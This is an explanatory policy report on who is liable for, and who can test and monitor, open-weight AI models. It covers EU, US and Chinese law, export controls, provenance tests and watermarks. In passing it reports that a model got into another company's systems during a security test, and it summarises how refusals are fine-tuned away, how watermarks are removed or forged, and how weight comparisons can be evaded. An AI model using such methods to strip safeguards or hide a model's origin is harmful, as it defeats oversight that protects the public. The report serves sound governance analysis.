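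The open-source exemption does not cover providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model poses such risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Özcan and colleagues note that, because developers can't monitor a model after it is downloaded, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on their models.

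A separate exemption covers finished systems under an open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions or have to meet its transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI. The Belgian app is a paid product without such a licence, so it is not exempt.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to reach any such threshold.

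Some rough arithmetic shows how far below. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token. If the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the total was:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose the hobbyist used 51 examples, the number with which Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals, and each had 1,000 tokens. Going through them five times would take:

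6 × 70 billion × 255,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷

The threshold is about 20 million times the computing power the hobbyist would use. The rule is useful because it spares thousands of people from paperwork over small, harmless changes, but computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Even a modifier who exceeded the threshold would have duties only for the modification, and could claim the open-source exemption.

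The Act uses a different test for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Anyone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, however little computing power the change took. This is a better way to identify risky uses, but the rule is not yet in effect.

### What changed in the AI Act in 2026?

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the money does not go to injured people.

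An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, explains that it delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, for sensitive uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. It did not roll back any duties already in force, so developers of open-weight models kept the duties they had.

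The law also added two prohibited practices, effective 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), highlights a ban on "nudifier" apps. Giving such an app away under an open licence would not make it legal, because the open-source exemption does not cover prohibited practices.

### Who pays under the EU's product liability rules?

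An injured person can seek compensation under Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products. Software, including AI, now clearly counts as a product. The directive replaces rules from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market or into use after that date.

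The injured person must show that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. This could matter a great deal for AI models, where the cause of harm may be hard to trace among billions of weights.

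According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive also covers property that a product damages and private data that it destroys. If the Belgian app had given investment advice that lost the customer money, she would have needed a different legal basis for her claim.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who uploads a program is not liable under it. But a company that builds that program into a product is liable for defects in the whole product, including the free part. An "as is" clause in the open-source licence does not protect the company, because the directive does not let companies exclude their liability to an injured person by contract.

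It is unclear whether the directive's exemption for open-source software covers open-weight models. The directive's explanatory text describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, and weights do not fit this description well. It is also unclear whether a for-profit company acts outside commercial activity when it gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Charging for the model would make the activity commercial, but many developers make money from free models indirectly. The AI Act's exemption has different conditions, so a developer could qualify under one law and not the other.

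The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by October the Parliament's centrist parties were arguing over whether to bring such rules back. A Green member compared AI with ordinary goods: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works well for a finished app but less well for weights that a stranger has altered, because the maker of a charger does not usually publish the means to rebuild it.

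### What do American state laws add?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report the most serious incidents to the state, which can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

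The law treats publishing weights as deploying a model, so open-weight developers have no general exemption. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One customer's liver damage is far below that threshold, and the law gives her no right to sue. It would not cover the hobbyist either, because the hobbyist used almost no computing power.

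New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, which also aims to prevent disasters. From 1 January 2027, it is due to require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An American customer would have to rely mainly on ordinary rules about negligence and defective products, which vary by state. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

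A lawsuit in Florida suggests how courts might treat the original developer. The mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued both Google and the chatbot company Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let the claims against Google go ahead, partly because Google had allegedly taken a substantial part in building its models into the chatbot. The parties later settled, so the court never ruled on who was responsible. A developer that only publishes weights and has never heard of the app would have a much better defence than a company that helped build it.

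### What does China's framework change?

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists separate safety responsibilities for model developers, service providers and system users, with guidance for each. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, published this version on 14 September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has described TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body.

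The framework acknowledges that open models have removable safeguards and no universal fix, and that outsiders struggle to check the safeguards of closed models. TC260 also warns that AI systems are hard to interpret, which makes it harder to trace an error and hold someone responsible.

Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants developers and open-source communities to work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security duties. A television interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) describes the new version of the framework as drawing red lines for downloading and using open models. The framework is non-binding guidance, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in the interview that regulators could still use it to judge a company's conduct.

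China also lacks some of the testing this approach needs. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under China's internet regulator, said there were still no regular professional tests for poisoned data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safeguards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

Courts decide compensation. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court applies a fault-based standard to generative AI software, so an injured person must show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. According to an official commentary, the more autonomous the AI is, the more care its developers and providers must take compared with its users. The standard is stricter for robots and other physical AI. The injured app customer would probably find it harder to win a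 claim under the fault-based standard than under the EU's new rules.

### Who would answer for the injury in the example?

An investigator could start by putting the customer's question many times to the original model, the modified copy and the complete app to find out which step introduced the fault. If the original answers safely and the modified copy does not, the hobbyist's fine-tuning is the likely cause. If only the complete app gives dangerous answers, the fault is probably in the app company's instructions or in documents it supplied. Public weights help because anyone who still has both copies can repeat the test. The app company's records are also essential, since only they show which version ran and what answer the customer received.

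The app company has the clearest duty. It chose the model, sold the product and could have tested how it answered questions about medicines. Under the EU's new rules, it would probably have to pay compensation regardless of which step introduced the fault. It could try to recover the money from others, but the licence gives it no warranty and the hobbyist is hard to find. If an attacker had caused the harm by exploiting a flaw in the app, the company might also have had to report the flaw under EU cybersecurity rules that began to apply in September, described in the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

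The hosting site has a limited duty. EU law generally protects sites that store other people's material until they know it is illegal, after which they must act quickly. The modified copy may not be illegal, since people can use it for harmless purposes. A court might hold the site responsible if it had ignored a warning about the medical answers, but the outcome would be hard to predict.

The hobbyist has almost no specific duties. The modification is far below the AI Act's threshold, and a free upload is probably not a commercial activity. The customer could bring an ordinary negligence claim under national law if she could identify the hobbyist. A clear notice that the copy no longer refuses dangerous requests would help the hobbyist's defence and make the app company's choice look worse.

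Whether the developer is liable is disputed. It could argue that its model was free software, that the fault did not exist when it published the weights, and that the hobbyist's change broke the causal link between its model and the injury. The last two arguments would fail if the original model gave the same dangerous answer. The developer would also have a weaker case if its model card had exaggerated how well the refusals worked and the app company had relied on it.

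No one had a specific duty to check the modified copy before the app company downloaded it, and no one had to tell later users what the fine-tuning had removed. A short notice attached to the weights could have prevented the injury, and it would have cost less than compensating for the injury through a lawsuit.

### Should the original developer be liable?

The argument for holding the developer liable is that it makes the most important decision, whether to release the model, and can prepare for it. Before release, it can filter the training data, test the model with the safeguards removed, or decide not to publish. It cannot plausibly be surprised when someone removes the model's refusals. It also gains customers, reputation or investment from the release, while other people bear much of the risk.

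American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a simple comparison. A precaution is worth taking if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose extra testing costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving is $1 million, so skipping the testing would be careless. Without liability, a developer would not pay for the disaster, so it has little financial reason to make this calculation. However, nobody can estimate the chance of such a disaster with much confidence.

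There is also a practical reason to hold the developer responsible, because a victim may be unable to recover anything from anyone else. The hobbyist may be anonymous or have no money, and when a malicious user runs a model in private, no hosting site or app company is involved.

The first argument against holding a developer liable is that it gives up control over a model by publishing it. The Belgian company knew that its customers would ask about medicines and could test for that. If the developer had to pay for the company's mistakes, the company would have less reason to be careful.

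Liability could also reduce the number of open models. A closed provider can charge customers enough to cover expected claims, but a university or small company that gives its weights away has no such income, and it might face claims over thousands of derivatives it has never seen. Large companies could bear liability more easily than small ones, and developers in other countries might ignore the law. Adopters would then have fewer models to choose from, but the supply to people who intend harm would fall only a little.

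Each argument is strongest in a different situation. In the painkiller case, the app company was best placed to prevent the injury, so the developer should probably pay only if it misdescribed the model or if the original model had the same fault. When a malicious user uses a model to harm the public, there is no such company to hold responsible. It is then reasonable to ask whether the developer took the precautions that were known and affordable when it published the weights. This would not make the developer liable for every misuse, and a small developer of a weak model would face little risk of liability.

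Even that would not fully remedy the worst cases. A disaster could cost far more than the developer owns, and a company that would go bankrupt anyway has less reason to prevent further damage. Compensation also comes too late for the victims, which is the main argument for having governments test the most capable models before release.

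## Who can inspect and monitor partly open models?

Anyone with suitable hardware can inspect a partly open model's published weights, but nobody can monitor all the ways people use them. Before release, governments can inspect the model only if the developer cooperates or a law compels it to. After release, the developer, hosting sites and cloud companies each see only a small part of what people do with it.

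### How did open-weight models fall outside American testing?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

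The order does not mention open weights, and it states that nothing in the section on testing authorises compulsory licensing of new models. The test concerns hacking, so a model whose main danger is biological would not qualify because of that danger.

Officials finished the framework in early August and kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for coverage was classified but the framework was not. On 4 August officials described the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed on the meeting said the framework covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) cited a person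 familiar with the briefing, who said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

The exclusion may be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told companies at the same meeting that they might add open-weight models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

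Outsiders could not tell whether that happened. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

The administration had commercial reasons for leaving open models out. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice worldwide. Companies had also lobbied hard. Lawfare describes a letter against broad restrictions on open models from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) posted on its website, argued that American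 leadership would depend on a strong open ecosystem rather than on any single model. MacCarthy notes that the campaign originally opposed a different proposal, to restrict Chinese open models, and thinks it "overshot its mark".

### Should the framework include open-weight models?

The independent researcher Burak Oktenli defended the exclusion in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). A closed developer controls the model, its safeguards and the date when customers get it, so a review can examine a definite product. Other people soon compress an open-weight model, fine-tune it and connect it to new tools. Oktenli argues that a federal test of the original could be out of date within days but still leave users with a "misleading government-approved glow". He also fears that compulsory tests would favour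 large companies, which can withstand the delay, and would help China.

Oktenli suggests that the government say publicly which kinds of capability concern it, and that open-weight developers supply evaluations that others can repeat. He would focus official testing on complete systems, because an agent with passwords and network access can do things that a model file in a repository cannot.

MacCarthy replies that a model's ordinary use carries risks whether or not its developer publishes the weights. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into another company's systems during a security test because the testing firm had misconfigured the environment. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt that version from tests that the closed one should face.

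Oktenli's point about outdated tests is a good objection to testing only the version a developer plans to publish. It is a weaker objection to a worst-case test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, which estimates what derivative models could do, though better tools might later make that estimate too low. Another reason to test open-weight models before release is that a release cannot be undone.

But including open models would probably have changed little in 2026. The strongest ones were Chinese, and Chinese companies are unlikely to hand unreleased models to an American intelligence agency. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The main benefit would have been having a working procedure in place before an American company published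 a more capable model.

The exclusion may also hurt some companies that work with open weights. Nolan reports that some in the industry expect customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Letting these companies request a review would address that complaint and fit a scheme that is supposed to be voluntary.

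The American government already tests open-weight models outside the framework. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 this way, but such tests usually come too late to affect publication.

### What can British and European officials test?

Britain's AISI has no legal power to make developers submit models for testing. It tests some closed models before release with their developers' agreement, and it can download open-weight models like anyone else. Its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 appeared in December, after Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, so defenders could use the result to plan but it could not influence the release.

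The European Commission's AI Office has much more authority. It supervises compliance with the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission can now enforce. The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can request access to the model through the provider's service, or request the source code. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

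The Commission's power to recall a model would work well against a hosted service, but with an open-weight model the Commission could only have the official download removed and put pressure on hosting companies in Europe. Its power to ask for documents is more useful for open-weight models, because the Commission can use it to get training records that AISI cannot get by downloading the weights.

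Regulators need technical skill as well as authority. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids worth about €9 million for outside help in evaluating risks such as hacking and weapons. AISI cannot compel anyone, but it already has a large technical staff and publishes detailed comparisons of open and closed models, which is probably why so much of the public evidence on hacking with open-weight models comes from it.

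### Where can export controls act?

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. They work best where a few identifiable companies control something others need. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the controls can still be useful after developers lose control of published weights, if governments apply them at the right points.

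One such point is access to computing power, before a model is trained. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could slow the training of future models, open or closed, but it does not affect models that Chinese companies have already trained.

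Governments can also restrict a model while its developer still holds the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models but exempted published ones. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration was not enforcing those controls. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration's Commerce Department instead required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

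The order worked because every request went through Anthropic, but its legal basis is less certain. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

A government could require a licence before a developer publishes weights, but American courts might object. In the 1990s and in 2000, judges treated encryption source code as constitutionally protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are also speech, but recommends that any licensing scheme include protections for speech either way.

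Export controls can do little once a model has been published. One Just Security article warns that controls on open models would force developers to verify their users' identities, which would end open access without doing much to reduce foreign risks or domestic misuse. Another argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably lead the rest of the world to use Chinese models rather than slow China down.

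The American government has also considered measures against the Chinese developers themselves. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. American companies need a licence to supply restricted goods or technology to a listed firm, so a listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy from the United States. It would not in itself stop an American from downloading DeepSeek's weights. Lawfare reports two further ideas: financial sanctions and liability for companies that host Chinese models.

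MacCarthy thinks a ban on dangerous open-weight models could work, even though weights spread within minutes. Most people get them from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on computers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four. He compares such a ban with those on guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people break them. He proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical risks to address companies outside American jurisdiction.

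Ordinary companies would probably stop using a banned model, which would also reduce the number of badly secured copies online. But the groups that worry governments most, such as state hackers, could keep running it on their own hardware or on hardware rented abroad. The ban would also take the model away from defenders and researchers who obey the law, so the ban's value depends on how much of the danger comes from casual users.

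### What can a developer learn after people download its model?

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on the difficulty of monitoring AI systems in use. The report divides monitoring into six kinds, which the table applies to a provider that hosts its own model and to a developer whose model runs on other people's machines.

| Kind of monitoring | Provider of a hosted model | Developer of a downloaded model |
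|---|---|---|
| Whether the system works as intended | Errors and complaints from all users | Faults that users choose to report |
| Whether the service runs reliably | Its own server records | Nothing, unless an adopter shares its records |
| How people understand and use it | Conversations, within privacy rules | Surveys and public discussion |
| Attacks and misuse | Suspicious patterns of requests | Cases that become public |
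| Compliance with laws and rules | Checks on accounts and requests | Visible products and published derivatives |
| Effects on society | Some evidence from its own users | Outside research |

A developer could add a feature to its serving software that reports back on how each copy is used. But users could remove the feature or choose other software, and many run a model privately so that no outsider sees their data. The developer would therefore receive reports mostly from people who were not misusing the model.

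For lawful uses, much of the monitoring passes to the adopter. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers can record every question and answer, notice when accuracy falls and investigate complaints. It may know more about its own use than any outside provider. But it sees only its own copy, so it cannot tell whether other hospitals have the same problem unless they share their findings.

### Hosting sites, cloud companies and incident reports

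Sites such as Hugging Face can see who uploads a model, how that person describes it and how often people download it. They can scan the files for malicious code, require users to accept terms, or delete a model that breaks their rules. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a model a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board known for racist abuse. Copies kept circulating elsewhere, as did the models Civitai deleted, so this kind of moderation mainly stops people from finding a model by accident.

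Download counts measure interest in a model better than use. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month of the larger gpt-oss model, but some of these probably come from automated systems that fetch the same files every day. A company that downloads a model once and offers it to a million customers may add only one download, and a copy passed on by memory stick adds none. A sudden jump in downloads is a reason to look more closely at a model, but the count alone cannot show how many people use it or why.

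A cloud company that runs a model for its customers can monitor their prompts and ban abusers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often better placed than most to act, and prefers relying on them to export controls. A company that rents out bare machines knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but it usually doesn't know what they are running, and a server writing malware looks to it much like one summarising contracts.

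In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that trained large models with potentially dangerous abilities. Training a leading model takes thousands of processors for weeks, so a cloud company could plausibly notice it. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power, so rules triggered by unusually heavy use would miss most of the misuse that open weights make possible.

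Incident reports cover some of what these companies miss, though with the biases described earlier. In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and a central body to pass them on, because one flaw often affects several models. Telling the provider may be enough when the model is closed, but reports about an open-weight model need to reach everyone who hosts it or has built on it, and the developer rarely has a list of those people.

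### How can investigators match a derivative to its parent?

When a harmful copy of a model turns up, investigators may want to know which original it came from. Comparing the weights is more reliable than checking the parent model named on Hugging Face, because uploaders can leave that field blank or get it wrong.

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than an unrelated model would be. In 2025 Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford used this to build a statistical test, which gives the probability of seeing such a close match if the two models had separate origins. They tried it on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

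Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat a simple comparison by rearranging the model's internal units without changing its answers. A second test was designed to withstand this. It could also match parts of models, and it identified which parts of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had gone into a smaller Llama 3.2.

Investigators can often reach the suspect model only through a website, without a copy of its weights. They can still send the same prompts to the suspect model and its possible source, and check whether the answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested this approach in 2025 on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. They were right about 90 to 95% of the models they identified as derivatives, and they found 80 to 90% of the true derivatives.

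Results like these can mislead when derivatives are rare. Suppose a hosting site has 10,000 models, 100 of which are derived from one dangerous model. A test that finds 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models would flag 85 derivatives and 99 other models, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The site could use such a test to decide which models to examine, and then compare the weights before deleting anything.

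Comparing weights cannot settle disputes over distillation, because a student model's weights need not resemble its teacher's. Even if a comparison identified a derivative's parent with certainty, it would not show who made the changes or who used the result.

### Why do watermarks fail when the weights are public?

A watermark is a hidden pattern in text or images that shows they came from a particular model. In a well-known method for text, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a "green" and a "red" group before each choice. The serving software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens and calculate:

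z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens, and the formula assumes that each group contains half of the tokens. In a passage of 200 tokens, chance would produce about 100 green ones. If the detector finds 140, z is about 5.7, a score that chance would produce less than once in ten million passages.

The serving software adds the watermark pattern after the model produces its scores, so a person running their own copy can skip that step. The image model Stable Diffusion had the same weakness because its published code added a watermark in a separate step, which users could turn off by deleting a single line.

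Developers have tried training the watermark into the weights. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues did this for images in 2023 with a method called Stable Signature. Their detector recognised more than 90% of images cropped to a tenth of the original picture, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. The next year Hu, Jiang and colleagues removed the watermark by fine-tuning the part of the model that draws the final image, with little loss of quality. Gu, Li and colleagues found that further training on ordinary writing made a text model lose its learned watermark.

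Attackers can also forge watermarks. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in 2024 that an attacker could spend under $50 on queries and learn enough about several leading text watermarks to imitate or remove them more than 80% of the time. Finding a watermark is therefore useful evidence, but not proof. A missing watermark is evidence of almost nothing, since anyone using an open-weight model to deceive people has every reason to remove it.

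### What can outsiders test without permission?

Public weights make some kinds of oversight much easier. Outside researchers can run a model as often as they like, examine its internal calculations, remove its safeguards and publish their findings, all without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones of its time. Much of what is known about tampering, insecure code and hacking ability in open-weight models comes from such tests.

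Researchers who study a closed model depend on its provider. The terms of service may forbid attempts to break the safeguards, and in 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to suspend people who did this in good faith. The provider can also change the model or switch it off during a study. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, outsiders who were testing them as customers had to stop. Researchers can save a copy of an open-weight model, so the next team can test exactly the same model.

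Even when testing is allowed, it may not happen. The largest models need expensive hardware, and researchers tend to study the famous ones, so thousands of derivatives may get no attention. Nobody has to act on the results either. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, recommended that the government encourage and standardise audits of such models, and compel them if appropriate. Independent testing would be more useful with that kind of support, and much more useful if some of it took place before publication.

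### Which audits still need the withheld data?

Some questions concern how a model came to be, and the weights answer these badly.

- **Copyright and private data:** Testers can sometimes show that a model memorised a particular text. In 2025 Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's 70-billion-weight version had memorised some books almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Proving that a text was absent is much harder. In 2024 Duan, Suri and colleagues tested methods for telling whether a passage was in the training data, and in most cases these did barely better than guessing.
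- **Inflated test scores:** A model may do well on a public test because it saw the questions during training. An auditor with the data can search for them, while one without it can only write new questions and see whether the score falls.
- **Filtering:** Tests can show that a model knows little about viruses. They cannot show whether the developer removed the right documents, or whether a different prompt or some fine-tuning would bring the knowledge out.
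- **The source of a fault:** Outsiders who find a backdoor need the training data to establish whether someone planted it.
- **Distillation:** The saved exchanges with another company's model, if a developer kept them, would be far better evidence than similarities in style.

Even with the weights and training data, outsiders would need records from the developer's hosted service to see how often the company's filters failed or how it dealt with misuse.

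A developer could let an approved auditor search its data on the developer's own computers and publish only the findings. This would allow an audit without publishing the data, which would protect medical records and licensed books. Readers would have to trust the auditor, so a regulator should probably choose the auditor.

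## Are partly open systems riskier than closed or fully open ones?

An open-weight model with private training data is easier to misuse than a closed model, and about as easy to misuse as a fully open model of the same ability. Outsiders can check it better than a closed model but not as well as a fully open one. It probably carries a greater risk from hidden faults than either, because the developer has the data needed to trace a fault while adopters have the copies that need repair. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

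### Four views of partial openness

**Developers should release more.** In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls weights without data "open distribution" rather than an open model, because outsiders can't see how the developer built the model. The institute's standard is the top class of the Linux Foundation's framework, but it would accept a thorough, auditable account of the training data in place of the data itself.

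Ai2, an American non-profit that makes the fully open Olmo models, takes a similar view. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust should come from evidence that independent researchers can examine, not from a developer's assurances. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, GeekWire reported that Ai2's Hannaneh Hajishirzi contrasted it with Olmo, which comes with tools for looking into its training data.

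This is a good argument about scrutiny, but publishing the data would not make a model harder to misuse. Removing Olmo's refusals is the same task as removing those of gpt-oss.

**Withholding parts is prudent.** In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accept that openness had done more good than harm until then, but they expect some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people can find and fix its flaws. They think this balance will shift for AI, since attackers can learn about possible exploits from open models, while fixes are slow to develop and may never reach users. They recommend standards based on the risks of releasing different combinations of components, and controlled access for researchers and auditors.

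That reasoning justifies withholding some things. For example, if a developer filtered documents about biological weapons out of its training data, a list of those documents would show attackers what to read. A list of the ordinary websites it kept would be far less useful to them.

Companies also have reasons other than safety for secrecy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who expected people to realise that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise". It also reports that other observers noticed companies becoming secretive around when their models became economically useful.

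**The risk depends almost entirely on whether the model's weights are public.** A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, lists three defences that developers of closed models rely on: training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, and denying access to dangerous people. All three fail once the weights are public, whatever else the developer publishes or withholds.

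The post does not call for a ban on open models, and describes open-source software as one of humanity's most valuable public goods. It warns that the only defence anyone has proposed against a very dangerous open model is intrusive global surveillance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that by the time such a model appeared, far stronger closed systems would probably catch any terrorists who used it. His reply assumes that AI will improve so quickly that a model about a year behind will be hopelessly outmatched. In hacking, open models already lag closed ones by less than that.

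This view seems mostly right for misuse. The main exception is a detailed recipe for adding a dangerous skill late in training, which could help an attacker who already has the weights. But the view has little bearing on hidden faults, where the training data matter much more.

**Restricting weights may reduce safety.** Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that people who lose access to open models will turn to smuggled chips, informal copies or foreign providers, where oversight is weaker. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, and a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

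These examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns restrictions on open weights. They also don't show how many people gave up instead. A restriction can make some users harder to monitor and still reduce total misuse.

Gomes would put controls into the chips instead. The chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and check in periodically with an authority. He acknowledges that older chips would lack these controls for years and that the plan depends on a handful of manufacturers. Like the EU's thresholds, the record of training runs would miss the removal of a model's refusals.

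### How do the three kinds of release compare?

The table compares models of equal ability. Some real releases do not fit a single column. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of BLOOM, whose developers published its weights, data and code but restricted how people could use them.

| Risk | Closed | Open-weight with private data | Fully open | Source of the difference |
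|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The provider can filter, monitor and ban | Users can remove refusals and run the model unseen | The same, with some extra help from published recipes | The released weights |
| Hidden faults | The provider can search the data and repair the model | The developer has the data, but adopters have the copies | Anyone can search the data and attempt a repair | The combination |
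| Patching | One update reaches every user | Each adopter has to install the update | The same, but adopters can also redo part of the training | Mainly the released weights |
| Accountability | One company runs the model and keeps the records | Several parties are involved, and one holds the training records | Several parties are involved, but the original training is documented | The released weights, made worse by withheld records |
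| Outside scrutiny | Outsiders depend on the provider's permission | Outsiders can test the model but not how the developer made it | Outsiders can examine both | Released weights help; withheld data limit what outsiders can learn |

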